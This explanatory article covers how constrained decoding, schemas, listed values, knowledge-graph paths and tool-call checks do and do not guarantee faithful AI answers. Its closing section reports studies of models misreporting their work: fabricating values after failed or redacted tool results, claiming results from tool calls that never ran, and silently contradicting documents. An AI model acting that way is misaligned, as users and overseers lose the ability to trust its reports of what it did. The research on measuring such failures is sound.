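# What constrained decoding and structured sources can guarantee about the faithfulness of AI answers

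## What it means to guarantee that an answer is faithful

Many AI systems answer questions from a particular source, such as a contract, a maintenance manual, a table of sales figures, a database, or a knowledge graph (facts stored as links between named things). An answer is *faithful* if it states what is in the source and nothing that the source does not support. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give faithful answers, but not always. Some uses require more reliability, so engineers build systems that cannot make certain errors. Software can restrict the output to a fixed format, copy quotations directly from the document, or fill in every number from a database query. A property is *guaranteed by construction* if, under conditions the builder can state, the system cannot produce an output without it. Such guarantees fully ensure some parts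 of faithfulness but provide no assurance about others.

### How a model writes, and why it can contradict its source

A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, as *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) describes. The probability of a whole answer t₁ … tₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

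p(t₁ … tₙ | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · p(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The loop stops when the pick is a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

The probabilities come from training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of Hungary is", which a model will probably continue with "Budapest" without needing a document. To get answers from a source, developers add *retrieval*, in which search software finds passages relevant to the question and puts them into the model's input. This changes the input but not the loop. The model never reads a value out of the passage the way a program reads a field in a database. The passage affects the next-token probabilities, but what the model learned in training may favor different tokens, and either can have the stronger effect.

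Fouilhé and colleagues tested how often models answer from their training instead of from the prompt. They gave 31 openly available models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" On average, the models answered with the real, memorised capital about 30% of the time, and larger models did so more often. The rate also depended on phrasing. In one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence to complete that began "Of course" changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points.

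Commercial models seem to follow the supplied text more often. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a single contradicting sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Results in this literature vary widely. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes studies in which models often ignore the context they are given. Jeripity Venkata attributes much of the disagreement to experimental set-up, since models follow a passage with one name crudely swapped far less often than a fluent passage making the same false claim. A builder can push the rate close to 100%, but nothing in the token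 loop can ensure that it reaches 100%.

Safety training is another cause of unfaithful answers. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents in each pair differed only in whether the central claim agreed with or contradicted what models learn in training. All 22 model versions tested summarised the contradicting documents less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, and 66.7% of its summaries of contradicting documents were faithful. But the scoring counts refusals and hedged wording as failures, and on safety topics Claude usually failed by refusing openly. After the open model Tulu-3 70B went through a training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, 46.9% of its summaries on safety topics stated the opposite of the document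 without any sign of the change.

### Faithful, true and responsive

In the earlier Polish example, the source gives the capital of Poland as London. The answer "London" is therefore faithful even though it is false, and the correct answer, "Warsaw", is unfaithful. "Poland has a capital" is both faithful and true, but it doesn't help someone who asked which city it is.

A guarantee of faithfulness covers only the first of these qualities, which is sometimes what the user needs. Zahraei and colleagues give the example of software that extracts clinical notes, which should preserve the symptoms a patient reported even where they conflict with medical knowledge. They also accept a summary as faithful if it reports the claim intact and then adds a separate, visible disclaimer, so a system can report an error in the source and still flag it.

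Responsiveness is easy to forget because a vague answer is easy to keep faithful. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of accuracy tests from Google, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks for the main reasons third-quarter revenue fell and is told that the company faced challenges which affected its revenue. The annual report supports every word of that reply. They mark such replies "ineligible" and count them as wrong, since a model could otherwise earn a high score by giving vague answers.

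Definitions of faithfulness differ on borderline cases. *Averaging Bias* (2026) requires every factual claim in a sentence to have direct support in the source or follow from it trivially. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) puts sentences that need outside knowledge to verify in a separate category between faithful and unfaithful. If a document names only a city and a summary adds the correct country, the summary is unfaithful under the first definition and falls in between under the second. A builder who promises faithfulness therefore has to say which definition they are using.

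### Support and reliance

Readers take a citation as evidence of both *support* and *reliance*. Support means that the cited passage backs the claim. Reliance means that the model used the passage to produce the claim, rather than attaching it afterwards.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) illustrates the gap with the answer "The capital of Germany is Berlin", which cites a document containing that exact sentence. The document clearly supports the answer, but the model could have written "Berlin" from memory and then looked for a matching passage, and the printed answer would be identical. The paper's terms differ from those used here. It calls support "correctness", and it calls a citation "faithful" only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement.

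An answer looks the same whether or not the model relied on the source it cites, so a test of reliance has to change the input. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The answer stayed the same and the citation moved to the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still in the input. The citation moved for about one claim in seven on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, about one in eleven on a third, and 2.9% of claims on web passages. Wallat and colleagues had found up to 57% in a larger model, but they used different wording and scored only part of the records, so the two rates do not show a trend. The test can show that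 a citation depended on surface wording, but a citation that does not move may still have been added after the model settled on its answer.

### Construction, checking and estimation

Constrained decoding is the clearest case of a guarantee by construction. *Imprompt* (2026) defines a constraint as a yes-or-no test on strings that a program can always decide, and constrained decoding as generation whose result must pass the test. At each step of generation, software blocks every token that would break the constraint. One condition of this guarantee is that the software works correctly. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) cites bugs in carefully engineered, peer-reviewed decoders as the reason for proving an algorithm correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

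A builder can also let the model write freely, run the same test on the finished text, and release the text only if it passes. The guarantee is just as good for the user. In *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining*, Rath (2026) proved that blocking during generation and rejecting afterwards accept exactly the same set of strings for a system that writes MLIR, a language used inside compilers for machine-learning software.

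The system must discard outputs that fail the check and try again. If an unconstrained attempt passes with probability a, the system needs 1/a attempts on average. Rath measured a low mean of 1.83 attempts. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports a much harder case, in which only 2 of 500 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fitted the grammar. At that rate, a system needs about 250 attempts per answer, and one that stops after five will return an answer only about 2% of the time. If no attempt passes, the system must return nothing. A system that sends a failed attempt has no guarantee, even if it logs the failure.

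Blocking tokens can keep a model from finishing its output. In a trial on ten prompts, Rath's step-by-step version finished with valid text on two and hit the length limit on the other eight. Blocking can also change which valid output the model produces. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes that blocking token by token distorts the model's probabilities, while discarding whole invalid outputs preserves the relative probabilities of the valid ones.

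*Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026), which deals with chains of program translations, ranks a guarantee that holds for every input above one that holds only where a check has run and passed. This is consistent with the equivalence above, because the two are equally strong for the answers a user receives. With the higher-ranked guarantee, we also know in advance that the next input will be handled correctly. The paper also proves that the guarantees of the individual steps establish no more for the whole chain than the weakest of them does, which matters for any system with several steps.

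When no program can decide whether an answer is faithful, we can only estimate how often a system's answers are. Someone runs the system on a sample of questions, has people or another model grade the answers, and reports a rate, perhaps with a statistical bound on the error to expect in similar questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, plus or minus 2.1, on the document-based part of Cheng and colleagues' tests. A reader can't tell from such a rate whether a particular answer is faithful. The grading is also unreliable. Against human ratings of 320 responses, their best model judge scored 85 out of 100 at identifying grounded responses and 46 at identifying ungrounded ones, on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms.

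### Four designs

In *grammar-constrained generation*, the builder writes a grammar, a finite set of rules that defines which strings are allowed, and the decoder prevents the model from producing any other string. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) cites an early example, PICARD, which restricted models to valid SQL, the standard language for database queries. The rules govern only the form of the output, so a valid output can still contain a wrong value.

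*Retrieval with mandatory citation* gives the model numbered passages and requires each sentence to cite one. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence and rejected the whole answer if any sentence broke the rule. Code can enforce this rule, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the cited passage supports the sentence.

When an answer is *computed by a program*, the model translates the question into code or a logical formula, and other software works out the result. The result follows from the code or formula, which may not match the question. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) call the result of a silent mistranslation a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider it worse than no certificate because it passes scrutiny that a prediction without a certificate would fail.

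An answer *read from a database* comes from a structured source, which keeps its contents in named fields or relations. The model writes a query and the database returns the stored values exactly. The *interpretation*, the specific reading of the question that the query computes, can still be wrong, especially if the system chooses between two readings without telling the user.

All four guarantees can hold even when the output is wrong or useless. In one part of Rath's tests, only 36.4% of the programs that passed the validity check computed the right function. One of the checkers accepted an empty output as a valid program until Rath added a test for it.

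### Which properties a machine can decide

"Faithful" is too broad a term for a specification. A builder will usually want several of the following properties, which differ in what it takes to establish them.

| Property | Meaning | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed output | The output fits the grammar or schema (the description of permitted fields, types and values) | Running code: a parser or validator |
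| Cited source exists | Every citation points to a document or record that the system holds | Comparing strings: look up the identifier |
| Verbatim quotation | The quoted passage appears character for character in the source | Comparing strings |
| Exact values | Each number, date or name equals the stored or computed value it reports | Comparing strings, given a link from each value to its origin and a rule for rounding |
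| Result follows from the data | The query or program, run on the source, yields the stated result | Running code |
| Support | The cited passage really backs the claim | Judgement of meaning |
| Reliance | The model used the cited passage to produce the claim | Neither, from the answer alone; reruns with altered passages give evidence |
| Right interpretation | The system computed the reading of the question that the user intended | Judgement of meaning, sometimes possible only for the user |
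| Nothing important omitted | The answer includes everything in the source that would change what the user concludes | Judgement of meaning and of importance |

Mechanical guarantees are useful because systems without them can misquote their sources. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that earlier methods for inserting quotations into free text altered the quoted words, in some cases citing passages that appear nowhere in the source. A string comparison catches every such error, but it doesn't catch a quotation shortened in a way that changes its meaning. For example, "open the valve" appears character for character in "do not open the valve".

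The last row is the hardest to guarantee. Kekatos and colleagues discuss an objection by Chan and colleagues that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more from it than its premises support. They accept that this limits formal methods, though less so for arithmetic. Their example is VeriFin, which uses a logic solver to check financial claims against companies' filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

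## Restricting output to a grammar, a schema or listed values

Developers mostly use constrained decoding to make a model write JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data as named fields with values. They describe the fields in a schema, usually written in JSON Schema, and the decoder enforces it. A schema can also list the values that a field may take. If those values come from a database, the schema contains some of the source's content as well as specifying the form of the answer.

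### The masking loop

Before generation starts, software compiles the schema into a context-free grammar, in which a piece can contain others of the same kind, to any depth. JSON needs this because objects can contain other objects. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives nesting as the reason for choosing such grammars over finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states and so cannot track deeply nested brackets. The parser, which reads text according to the grammar, keeps a stack, a record of everything opened but not yet closed.

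The decoder then repeats five steps for each token:

1. The parser reads the latest token and updates its stack.
2. The engine, the software that enforces the grammar, works out which tokens could come next.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. The decoder picks one of the remaining tokens in the usual way.

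For step 2, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the permitted set after the output x as

c(x) = { v ∈ V : xvy ∈ L for some string y }

where V is the model's vocabulary and L is the set of all strings that the grammar allows. A token v qualifies if at least one continuation y would turn the output into a complete, valid string. The end token qualifies only if x is already in L. If p(v | x) is the model's own probability for v, the decoder picks from

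q(v | x) = p(v | x) / Σ p(u | x), summing over all u in c(x)

for tokens in c(x), and q(v | x) = 0 for all others.

Suppose an insurer wants to extract the decision from letters about claims. Its schema has one required field, "decision", with two permitted values, "approved" and "denied". If we ignore optional spaces, only two outputs are valid: `{"decision":"approved"}` and `{"decision":"denied"}`. With a typical vocabulary, the loop might run like this:

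| Output so far | Some permitted tokens | Some blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | `{`, `{"` | `The`, `Sure` |
| `{"` | `dec`, `decision` | `status`, `}` |
| `{"decision` | `"`, `":"` | `s`, `,` |
| `{"decision":"` | `approved`, `denied`, `app` | `pending`, `unclear` |
| `{"decision":"approved` | `"`, `"}` | `,`, `ly` |
| `{"decision":"approved"}` | the end token | everything else |

The model makes one real choice here, in the fourth row. The schema settles the rest, apart from how the text splits into tokens.

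That splitting makes step 2 harder. The token `":"` covers three pieces of the grammar, since it closes the field name, adds the colon and opens the value. Other tokens cover only part of a piece. The same string can also be split in several ways. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives the example of three opening brackets in a row, which may be one token, two or three. An engine that requires tokens to start and end where grammar pieces do will block valid output. An engine that simplifies the check may let invalid output through. According to Li and colleagues, SynCode checks only the first two grammar pieces in each token, so it accepts some tokens it should block. Checking every token separately is slow, since Llama 3 has 128,000 of them and Gemma 3 has 262,000. Li and colleagues avoid this by sorting all possible stacks into classes and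 computing a mask for each class in advance.

### Conditions of the guarantee

The guarantee follows from the definition of c(x). If the grammar allows at least one string, the empty output can be completed, and every permitted token leaves an output that can still be completed. The end token is permitted only when the output is already valid. So every output that ends with the end token fits the grammar, however bad the model is.

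This argument assumes that the grammar allows exactly what the schema allows, that the engine computes c(x) correctly, that generation runs until the end token, and that nothing else in the system overrides the mask. Each of these can fail in practice.

Services stop generation after a set number of tokens, even if the output is incomplete. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured outputs*, describes an extreme case in JSON mode, an older feature that enforces JSON but no particular schema. JSON allows spaces and line breaks between its elements, so JSON mode may let a model without a clear instruction to write JSON produce "an unending stream of whitespace" until it reaches the limit.

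Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, built a decoder that reserves enough tokens to complete its output within a token limit. For each parser state, it computes an upper bound d on the number of tokens in the shortest completion. When K tokens remain, it discards any token that leads to a state with d > K − 1. Collura and colleagues proved that every output the decoder returns fits the grammar, and that it always returns one if d for the starting state is within the token limit. Otherwise, it reports that it cannot certify a completion.

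They tested it on 100 JSON tasks with three small open models and a limit of 120 tokens. All of its outputs were valid JSON and fitted their schemas. Four existing engines (Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar and SynCode) produced valid JSON in 88% to 96% of cases, and output that fitted the schema in 77% to 90%. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens barely improved the schema figures. Collura and colleagues attribute this to the engines letting the model keep opening new lists and objects, with no signal for when to start closing them.

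But guaranteed completion can hide an omission. Suppose a manual lists nine warnings and the output nears its token limit after the sixth. An ordinary decoder returns broken JSON, which the next program rejects. A decoder that keeps tokens in reserve closes the list after six warnings, and the result looks complete. Builders who use such a decoder should treat any output that came close to the limit as possibly incomplete.

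### Which schemas an engine can enforce

JSON Schema has many features, and engines differ widely in how many they support. For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 real schemas from public code repositories, web services and configuration files, and tested six engines on most of them. They counted the schemas each engine accepted without an error, then calculated its compliance rate, the share of those schemas for which it produced valid output. Builders would most like to know whether an engine allows exactly the outputs that a schema allows, but trying examples cannot establish this, because most schemas allow infinitely many outputs.

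The engines did well on simple schemas for function calls. The table shows their results on 1,240 hard schemas, each with 100 to 500 fields.

| Engine | Schemas accepted | Valid output | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |

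The comparison is rough because OpenAI's engine ran with the company's own model, while the others ran with a very small one, Llama-3.2-1B. Geng and colleagues also counted an engine as failing if it took more than 40 seconds to compile a schema or to generate the output, which explains most of Outlines's failures.

For a guarantee, the compliance rate matters more than the number of schemas accepted. OpenAI's engine rejected 91% of these schemas, but it returned an error message, so the builder could do something else. XGrammar accepted the most schemas but produced invalid output for more than half of them. Geng and colleagues found out why by running the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid examples. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid example in 38 of 45 feature categories, while Guidance did so in one. Engines can also be too strict. Llama.cpp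 blocked valid examples in 18 categories and Outlines in 16. This can make an answer less faithful, because the blocked output may be the one that matches the source.

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick) compares masking with validation and retries on the same 9,558 schemas. With the providers' own schema features, GPT-5 nano produced valid output for 50.2% of the schemas and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 77.9%. When the models wrote freely and a validator checked the results, the first attempt passed for 86% of schemas with GPT-5 nano and 91% with Gemini. After up to five retries, with the validator's error messages shown to the model, those rates rose to 94% and 98%. The average time per schema rose from 1.7 to 3.6 seconds for GPT-5 nano and from 1.9 to 3.1 seconds for Gemini.

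Most of that gain came from dropping the mask, because the validator handles schemas that the providers' engines reject. Retrying without the error messages did almost as well overall. The messages helped most on the largest schemas (more than 500 fields), where they raised GPT-5 nano's score from 86.6% to 92.1% in runs with reasoning. OpenAI's schema feature scored 9.5% there.

Lee and colleagues blame both theory and engineering for the low coverage of masking. They think a context-free grammar cannot express some features, such as rules that make one field depend on another. Engines also have trouble handling token boundaries, and complex text patterns can make the compiled grammar unmanageably large. Lee and colleagues count numeric limits among the theoretical obstacles, which seems too pessimistic. "A whole number from 0 to 130" is only a rule about digits, and OpenAI now supports minimum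 and maximum values. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* says Google does too.

Masking still makes sense when a schema is fully supported and a second attempt would take too long. It may also be better for unusual formats. JSON is common in training data, and Lee and colleagues caution that models may do worse at writing formats they have rarely seen.

Masking and retrying can both corrupt a value. Suppose a log records a temperature of −3 °C and the schema sets a minimum of 0. A mask blocks the minus sign, so the model may write 3. If a validator is used instead, it rejects −3 with an error stating the minimum, and the model may write 3 on the next attempt. A schema for extracting data should therefore set only limits that every possible source value meets.

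### What the providers promise

When OpenAI introduced schema enforcement in August 2024, training alone got its newest model to follow complex schemas 93% of the time in the company's own tests. Adding masking raised that to 100%. OpenAI now says the model will "always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema". Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises "always valid" output, and Google's *Structured outputs* describes responses that adhere to the developer's schema.

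OpenAI and Anthropic both list exceptions to the schema guarantee. Output may be incomplete if it reaches the token limit, and the model may refuse a request for safety reasons with a reply that doesn't fit the schema. Anthropic returns refusals with the status code for a successful request, so a program has to check the stop reason before it reads the output. OpenAI also warns that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes".

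Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalisation of listed values. If a schema permits "Conversation topic 3", Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3", with no error or warning. A program that uses the value to look up a record may then find nothing, or find the wrong record if two permitted values differ only in capitalisation.

Anthropic also supports fewer schema features than OpenAI or Google. It rejects schemas that refer to themselves or that limit the size of a number or the length of a string. Most of its software libraries work around this by moving the unsupported limits into the field descriptions, as text for the model to read. Some of the libraries then check the finished output against the original schema. This check, rather than the mask, enforces the limits, so the program has to handle outputs that fail.

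Anthropic's service accepts, without an error, a schema with an object field that lists no names, but Claude can only return an empty object for that field, so any information meant for it is lost. A builder might define a "specifications" field this way because every product has different ones. The output would be valid, but it would look as if the document contained no specifications. Anthropic recommends a list of name-value pairs instead.

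### Listing the permitted values

Software can restrict a field to real customers or products by reading their names from a database and listing them in the schema. The model then cannot invent a name. This works only for short lists because providers limit the number of values. OpenAI, for example, allows up to 1,000 per schema.

A builder who controls the decoder can store much longer lists in a prefix tree. Each path from the root spells one permitted value, token by token, and values that begin with the same tokens share the start of their path. To find the permitted next tokens, the decoder only has to look up the branches at its current position.

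*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) describes GENRE, a system that reads a text in which one name is marked and writes the title of the Wikipedia article about what the name refers to. Its prefix tree, built from about 6 million article titles, takes up around 600 megabytes. GENRE explores several candidate titles at once, usually about ten. Its running time depends on that number and on the length of the titles, not on how many titles the tree holds.

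De Cao and colleagues tested GENRE on six collections of texts, using the F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken entities into a score out of 100. GENRE averaged 79.6 without constraints, 85.1 with the tree of all titles, and 88.8 with a smaller tree for each name that held only likely candidates. Under the constraint, GENRE can write only titles that exist, so its remaining mistakes are titles of real articles about the wrong thing.

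*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* uses the example "There are two types of electricity: DC and AC", where "DC" should be linked to the Wikipedia article "Direct current". A decoder restricted to a tree of all Wikipedia titles could still choose the article on Washington, D.C. A short list of candidates, built separately for each input, could leave the city out. But if the software that builds the list omits "Direct current", the decoder can't produce the right answer.

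The list also has to stay current. De Cao and colleagues could add a new entity to GENRE by adding its name to the tree, without retraining the model. But a tree built last week lacks any customer who signed up yesterday and still contains any customer whose record has since been deleted. The constraint guarantees that each name in the output was in the database when the software built the tree.

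### Limiting reasoning to paths in a knowledge graph

Restricting output to listed names guarantees nothing about how the named things relate. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* also covers a task in which models extract facts from a text as triplets of subject, relation and object. The grammar restricts the triplets to 2.7 million entity names and 888 relation names from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. But it lets any entity be combined with any relation, so it would allow "Paris, cast member, oxygen". This suits the task, since a text may contain facts that Wikidata lacks, but it is too loose for a system that is supposed to answer from the graph.

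Graph-constrained reasoning closes this gap by putting whole paths into the prefix tree. The system finds the graph entry for something named in the question, then follows every link from that entry, up to a fixed number of steps. It writes each resulting path as text and builds the tree from these paths. The model can only write a path in the tree, so every link in its reasoning exists in the graph.

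Suppose a user asks where the director of the film *Gravity* was born. The tree might contain this path:

*Gravity* → director → Alfonso Cuarón → place of birth → Mexico City

The paths have to stay short because their number grows quickly with length. If every entry has 50 links, there are 50 paths of one step from any one entry, 2,500 of two steps and 125,000 of three.

The constraint doesn't ensure that the path answers the question. The same tree might contain *Gravity* → cast member → Sandra Bullock → place of birth → Arlington. Every link in this path is real, but it gives the birthplace of the film's star. The model still has to interpret the question correctly to choose the right path.

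The constraint also doesn't make the graph complete. If the graph has no birthplace for Cuarón, the right path is missing from the tree, and the decoder will make the model finish some other path unless the builder has added an entry for "no answer found". Missing links also limit negative answers. If the graph records no award for a director, the system can report that it found none, but not that the director never won one.

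### When no permitted answer is faithful

The insurer's schema has the same problem as a tree with a missing path. Its field "decision" permits only "approved" and "denied". Suppose a letter reads, "Your claim is pending. We will decide by 12 May." After the output `{"decision":"`, the model might give `pending` a probability of 0.90, `approved` 0.06 and `denied` 0.02, with the rest spread over other tokens. The mask leaves two of these:

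q(approved) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75

q(denied) = 0.02 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.25

The system reports an approval three times out of four, or every time if it always picks the most probable token. A better model wouldn't help, because both permitted outputs are unfaithful. From the output alone, a reader can't tell a false approval from a real one. OpenAI warns that a schema can lead to hallucinations when the input is "completely unrelated" to it, but here the output is wrong even though the letter is about what the schema describes.

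Before masking, the permitted tokens had a combined probability of only 0.08, so the model had put most of its probability on tokens the schema blocks. A builder who runs the decoder can log this sum and use low values as a warning to send the answer to a person for review. Some of these warnings will be false alarms, for instance where the model merely favoured `Approved` with a capital letter.

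Adding "not stated" to the permitted values makes a faithful output possible, but not necessarily likely. If the prompt never mentions the new option, the model may still give `pending` 0.90 and `not` only 0.01. The decoder would then pick "approved" about two times out of three (0.06 / 0.09). If the prompt explains when to use "not stated", the probabilities might change to 0.90 for `not`, 0.04 for `approved` and 0.01 for `denied`, and the decoder would pick "not stated" about 95% of the time.

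The model still has to judge whether the letter states a decision. It can answer "approved" for a pending claim, or "not stated" when the approval is buried in a long paragraph. The mask permits all three values for every letter, so it prevents neither error. Only tests on letters of each kind can show how often each error occurs.

The wording of the options also affects what counts as faithful. If the insurer's letter says the claim is pending, "not stated" is right for a field called "decision", because the insurer hasn't made one yet, but wrong for a field called "status", because the letter does state the status. "Not stated" can also cover letters that say the claim is pending, letters that don't mention it and letters that contradict themselves. If users would act differently in these cases, each one needs its own value.

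Many fields force a choice in ways that are easy to miss. A yes-or-no field has no value for missing information, and a required number field must contain a number even when the document doesn't give one. Google's documentation avoids this problem in its sample recipe schema by making the number for preparation time optional. The sample recipe gives a baking time but no preparation time, and the sample response leaves the field out. OpenAI requires every field to be present but lets a builder permit the empty value "null". The grammar for extracting facts from text permits an empty list, so a model that finds no facts doesn't have to invent any.

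Such options make the compiled grammar larger, and Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields and 16 fields with alternative types, such as "text or null", per request. It suggests staying within these limits by making fields required and having Claude fill in a reasonable default. That is risky when the answer has to come from a document, because the default then appears in the output as if the document had stated it. If a field already has a list of permitted values, adding "not stated" to the list avoids this problem and doesn't count towards either limit.

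## Choosing the source and the tool, and declining to answer

An answer can only be based on a source that the system has consulted, so before each answer the system has to determine whether to consult a source, which one, and what to look up. Most builders leave these choices to the model, which makes them by writing a *tool call*, a structured request that names a piece of software and the values to pass to it (the arguments). Constrained decoding can guarantee that the call is well formed and that the tool exists, but not that it is the right call.

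### Two valid calls, one right answer

Suppose a pump distributor has two stock tables, each with its own lookup tool. `stock_on_hand` counts every unit in a warehouse, while `stock_available` leaves out units reserved for other customers. Both take a product code and a warehouse name. A salesperson asks, "Can I sell 50 P-40 pumps from Leeds today?" Leeds holds 60, of which 48 are reserved.

| Call | Result | Answer |
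|---|---|---|
| `stock_available("P-40", "Leeds")` | 12 | No, only 12 are available |
| `stock_on_hand("P-40", "Leeds")` | 60 | Yes, Leeds has 60 |

A mask that permits only real tools, products and warehouses allows both calls. Both tables return exact numbers, and "Leeds has 60" is faithful to the table it came from, but that table can't support the "yes". Only the tools' names and descriptions show the difference, and the model has to interpret them correctly.

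Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, describes a checker that accepts a call if the tool is on the list of available tools, the call includes every required argument and no undeclared ones, and each value has a permitted type. If the list is correct, the checker rejects every call to an invented tool. But it can't reject arguments meant for one tool if they also fit another. Of 400 test calls that used another tool's arguments, 61 passed.

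Even so, enforcing the schema prevents many errors. Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke bad calls. When the models wrote their calls as free text, they invented a tool 34 times in 600 attempts. When they used an interface that enforced the schema, they did so 3 times, all in two small open models, and a complete mask would have made those 3 impossible too.

Many systems use a standard called the Model Context Protocol to connect models to tools on several servers, and two servers may offer tools with the same name. In Iyer's test of this case, the ten models made 154 faulty calls, 114 of which used a name that more than one server offered. Software can reject any call that doesn't also name the server. That makes the call's destination unambiguous, but the model may still name the wrong server.

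### How the failures show

Four failures can occur between the question and the result.

| Failure | What the log shows | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers from memory | No call | A fluent answer, possibly out of date |
| The model calls the wrong tool | A successful call | A real value that answers a different question |
| The model passes a valid but wrong argument | A successful call, often with no results or far too many | "None found", or an inflated total |
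| The model reports a result no tool returned | No call, or a call that returned nothing usable | A specific value that appears in no result |

In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) measured how often models skip a required tool call, using 750 questions where the tool's result contradicted what a model was likely to remember. The 19 models skipped the call on 11.8% to 28.5% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 skipped 15.6% and GPT-5.4 Mini 14.2%. Ignoring a result after calling the tool was rarer, at 5.5% or less for every model outside the Llama 3.1 family.

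Models also substitute one source for another. In one condition of *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), GPT-5.4 skipped the available report in about four of ten runs. On a version of the test that asked for a number, it read other files and received no part of the report on 97 of 145 questions. In 87 of those cases, its answer had more digits than the report prints, so a reader comparing the two could tell that the number came from elsewhere. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that 26.7% of the web pages Claude Fable 5 tried to read were on sites its searches had not turned up. Addresses that models recalled this way failed much more often than addresses they found by searching.

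Some models call the wrong tool far more often than others. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted look-alike tools beside the real ones. On average, 1.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's calls in a task went to a look-alike, compared with 17.8% for GPT-5.2 and 31.1% for GPT-4.1. The commercial models called look-alikes with inflated descriptions more often than any other kind. When the task was to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called an "advanced" unit converter instead of the ordinary one.

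Showing the model fewer tools can help. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 87.1% of the time from shortlists of five, and 93.1% when the shortlist's length varied with the question. But the model can't pick a tool that is missing from its shortlist. With 3,251 tools available, the shortlists of five included the correct tool for only 64.7% of questions, and the variable-length shortlists for 61.9%.

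Wrong arguments are hard to notice because many services don't report them. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial data services and found one that returned 28,417 people for the job level `vp` and none for `vice_president`. Neither call produced an error, because the schema described the field only as text. For another field, the description gave only one of at least 18 permitted values as an example. Twelve models made 88 attempts to fill in that field, and every attempt used a value the service did not recognise. When the researchers listed the permitted values in the schema, none of 89 attempts failed. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform carried the calls, but they have released the record of every call.

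An incomplete list of accepted values causes a different error. One car-search service described a vehicle's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked to find certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars.

When a model reports a result that no tool returned, the surrounding software can be part of the cause. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied 13 mostly older models, which reported tool results when no call had run in 0% to 42.5% of cases. If a model wrote a call and a final answer in the same output, the software accepted the answer without running the call.

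Models also invent results when a tool call runs but fails. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents with deliberately faulty tools, and 6% to 26% of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. Partial data raised the figure to as much as 38%. When a tool denied access, the agents mostly reported that they had failed.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper split when they forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that always returned an unusable result. In 14.1% of its replies, the model gave a value anyway or invented a reason for withholding one. It never did this when the tool reported an error or a timeout, but did it 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success and the value read "[REDACTED]".

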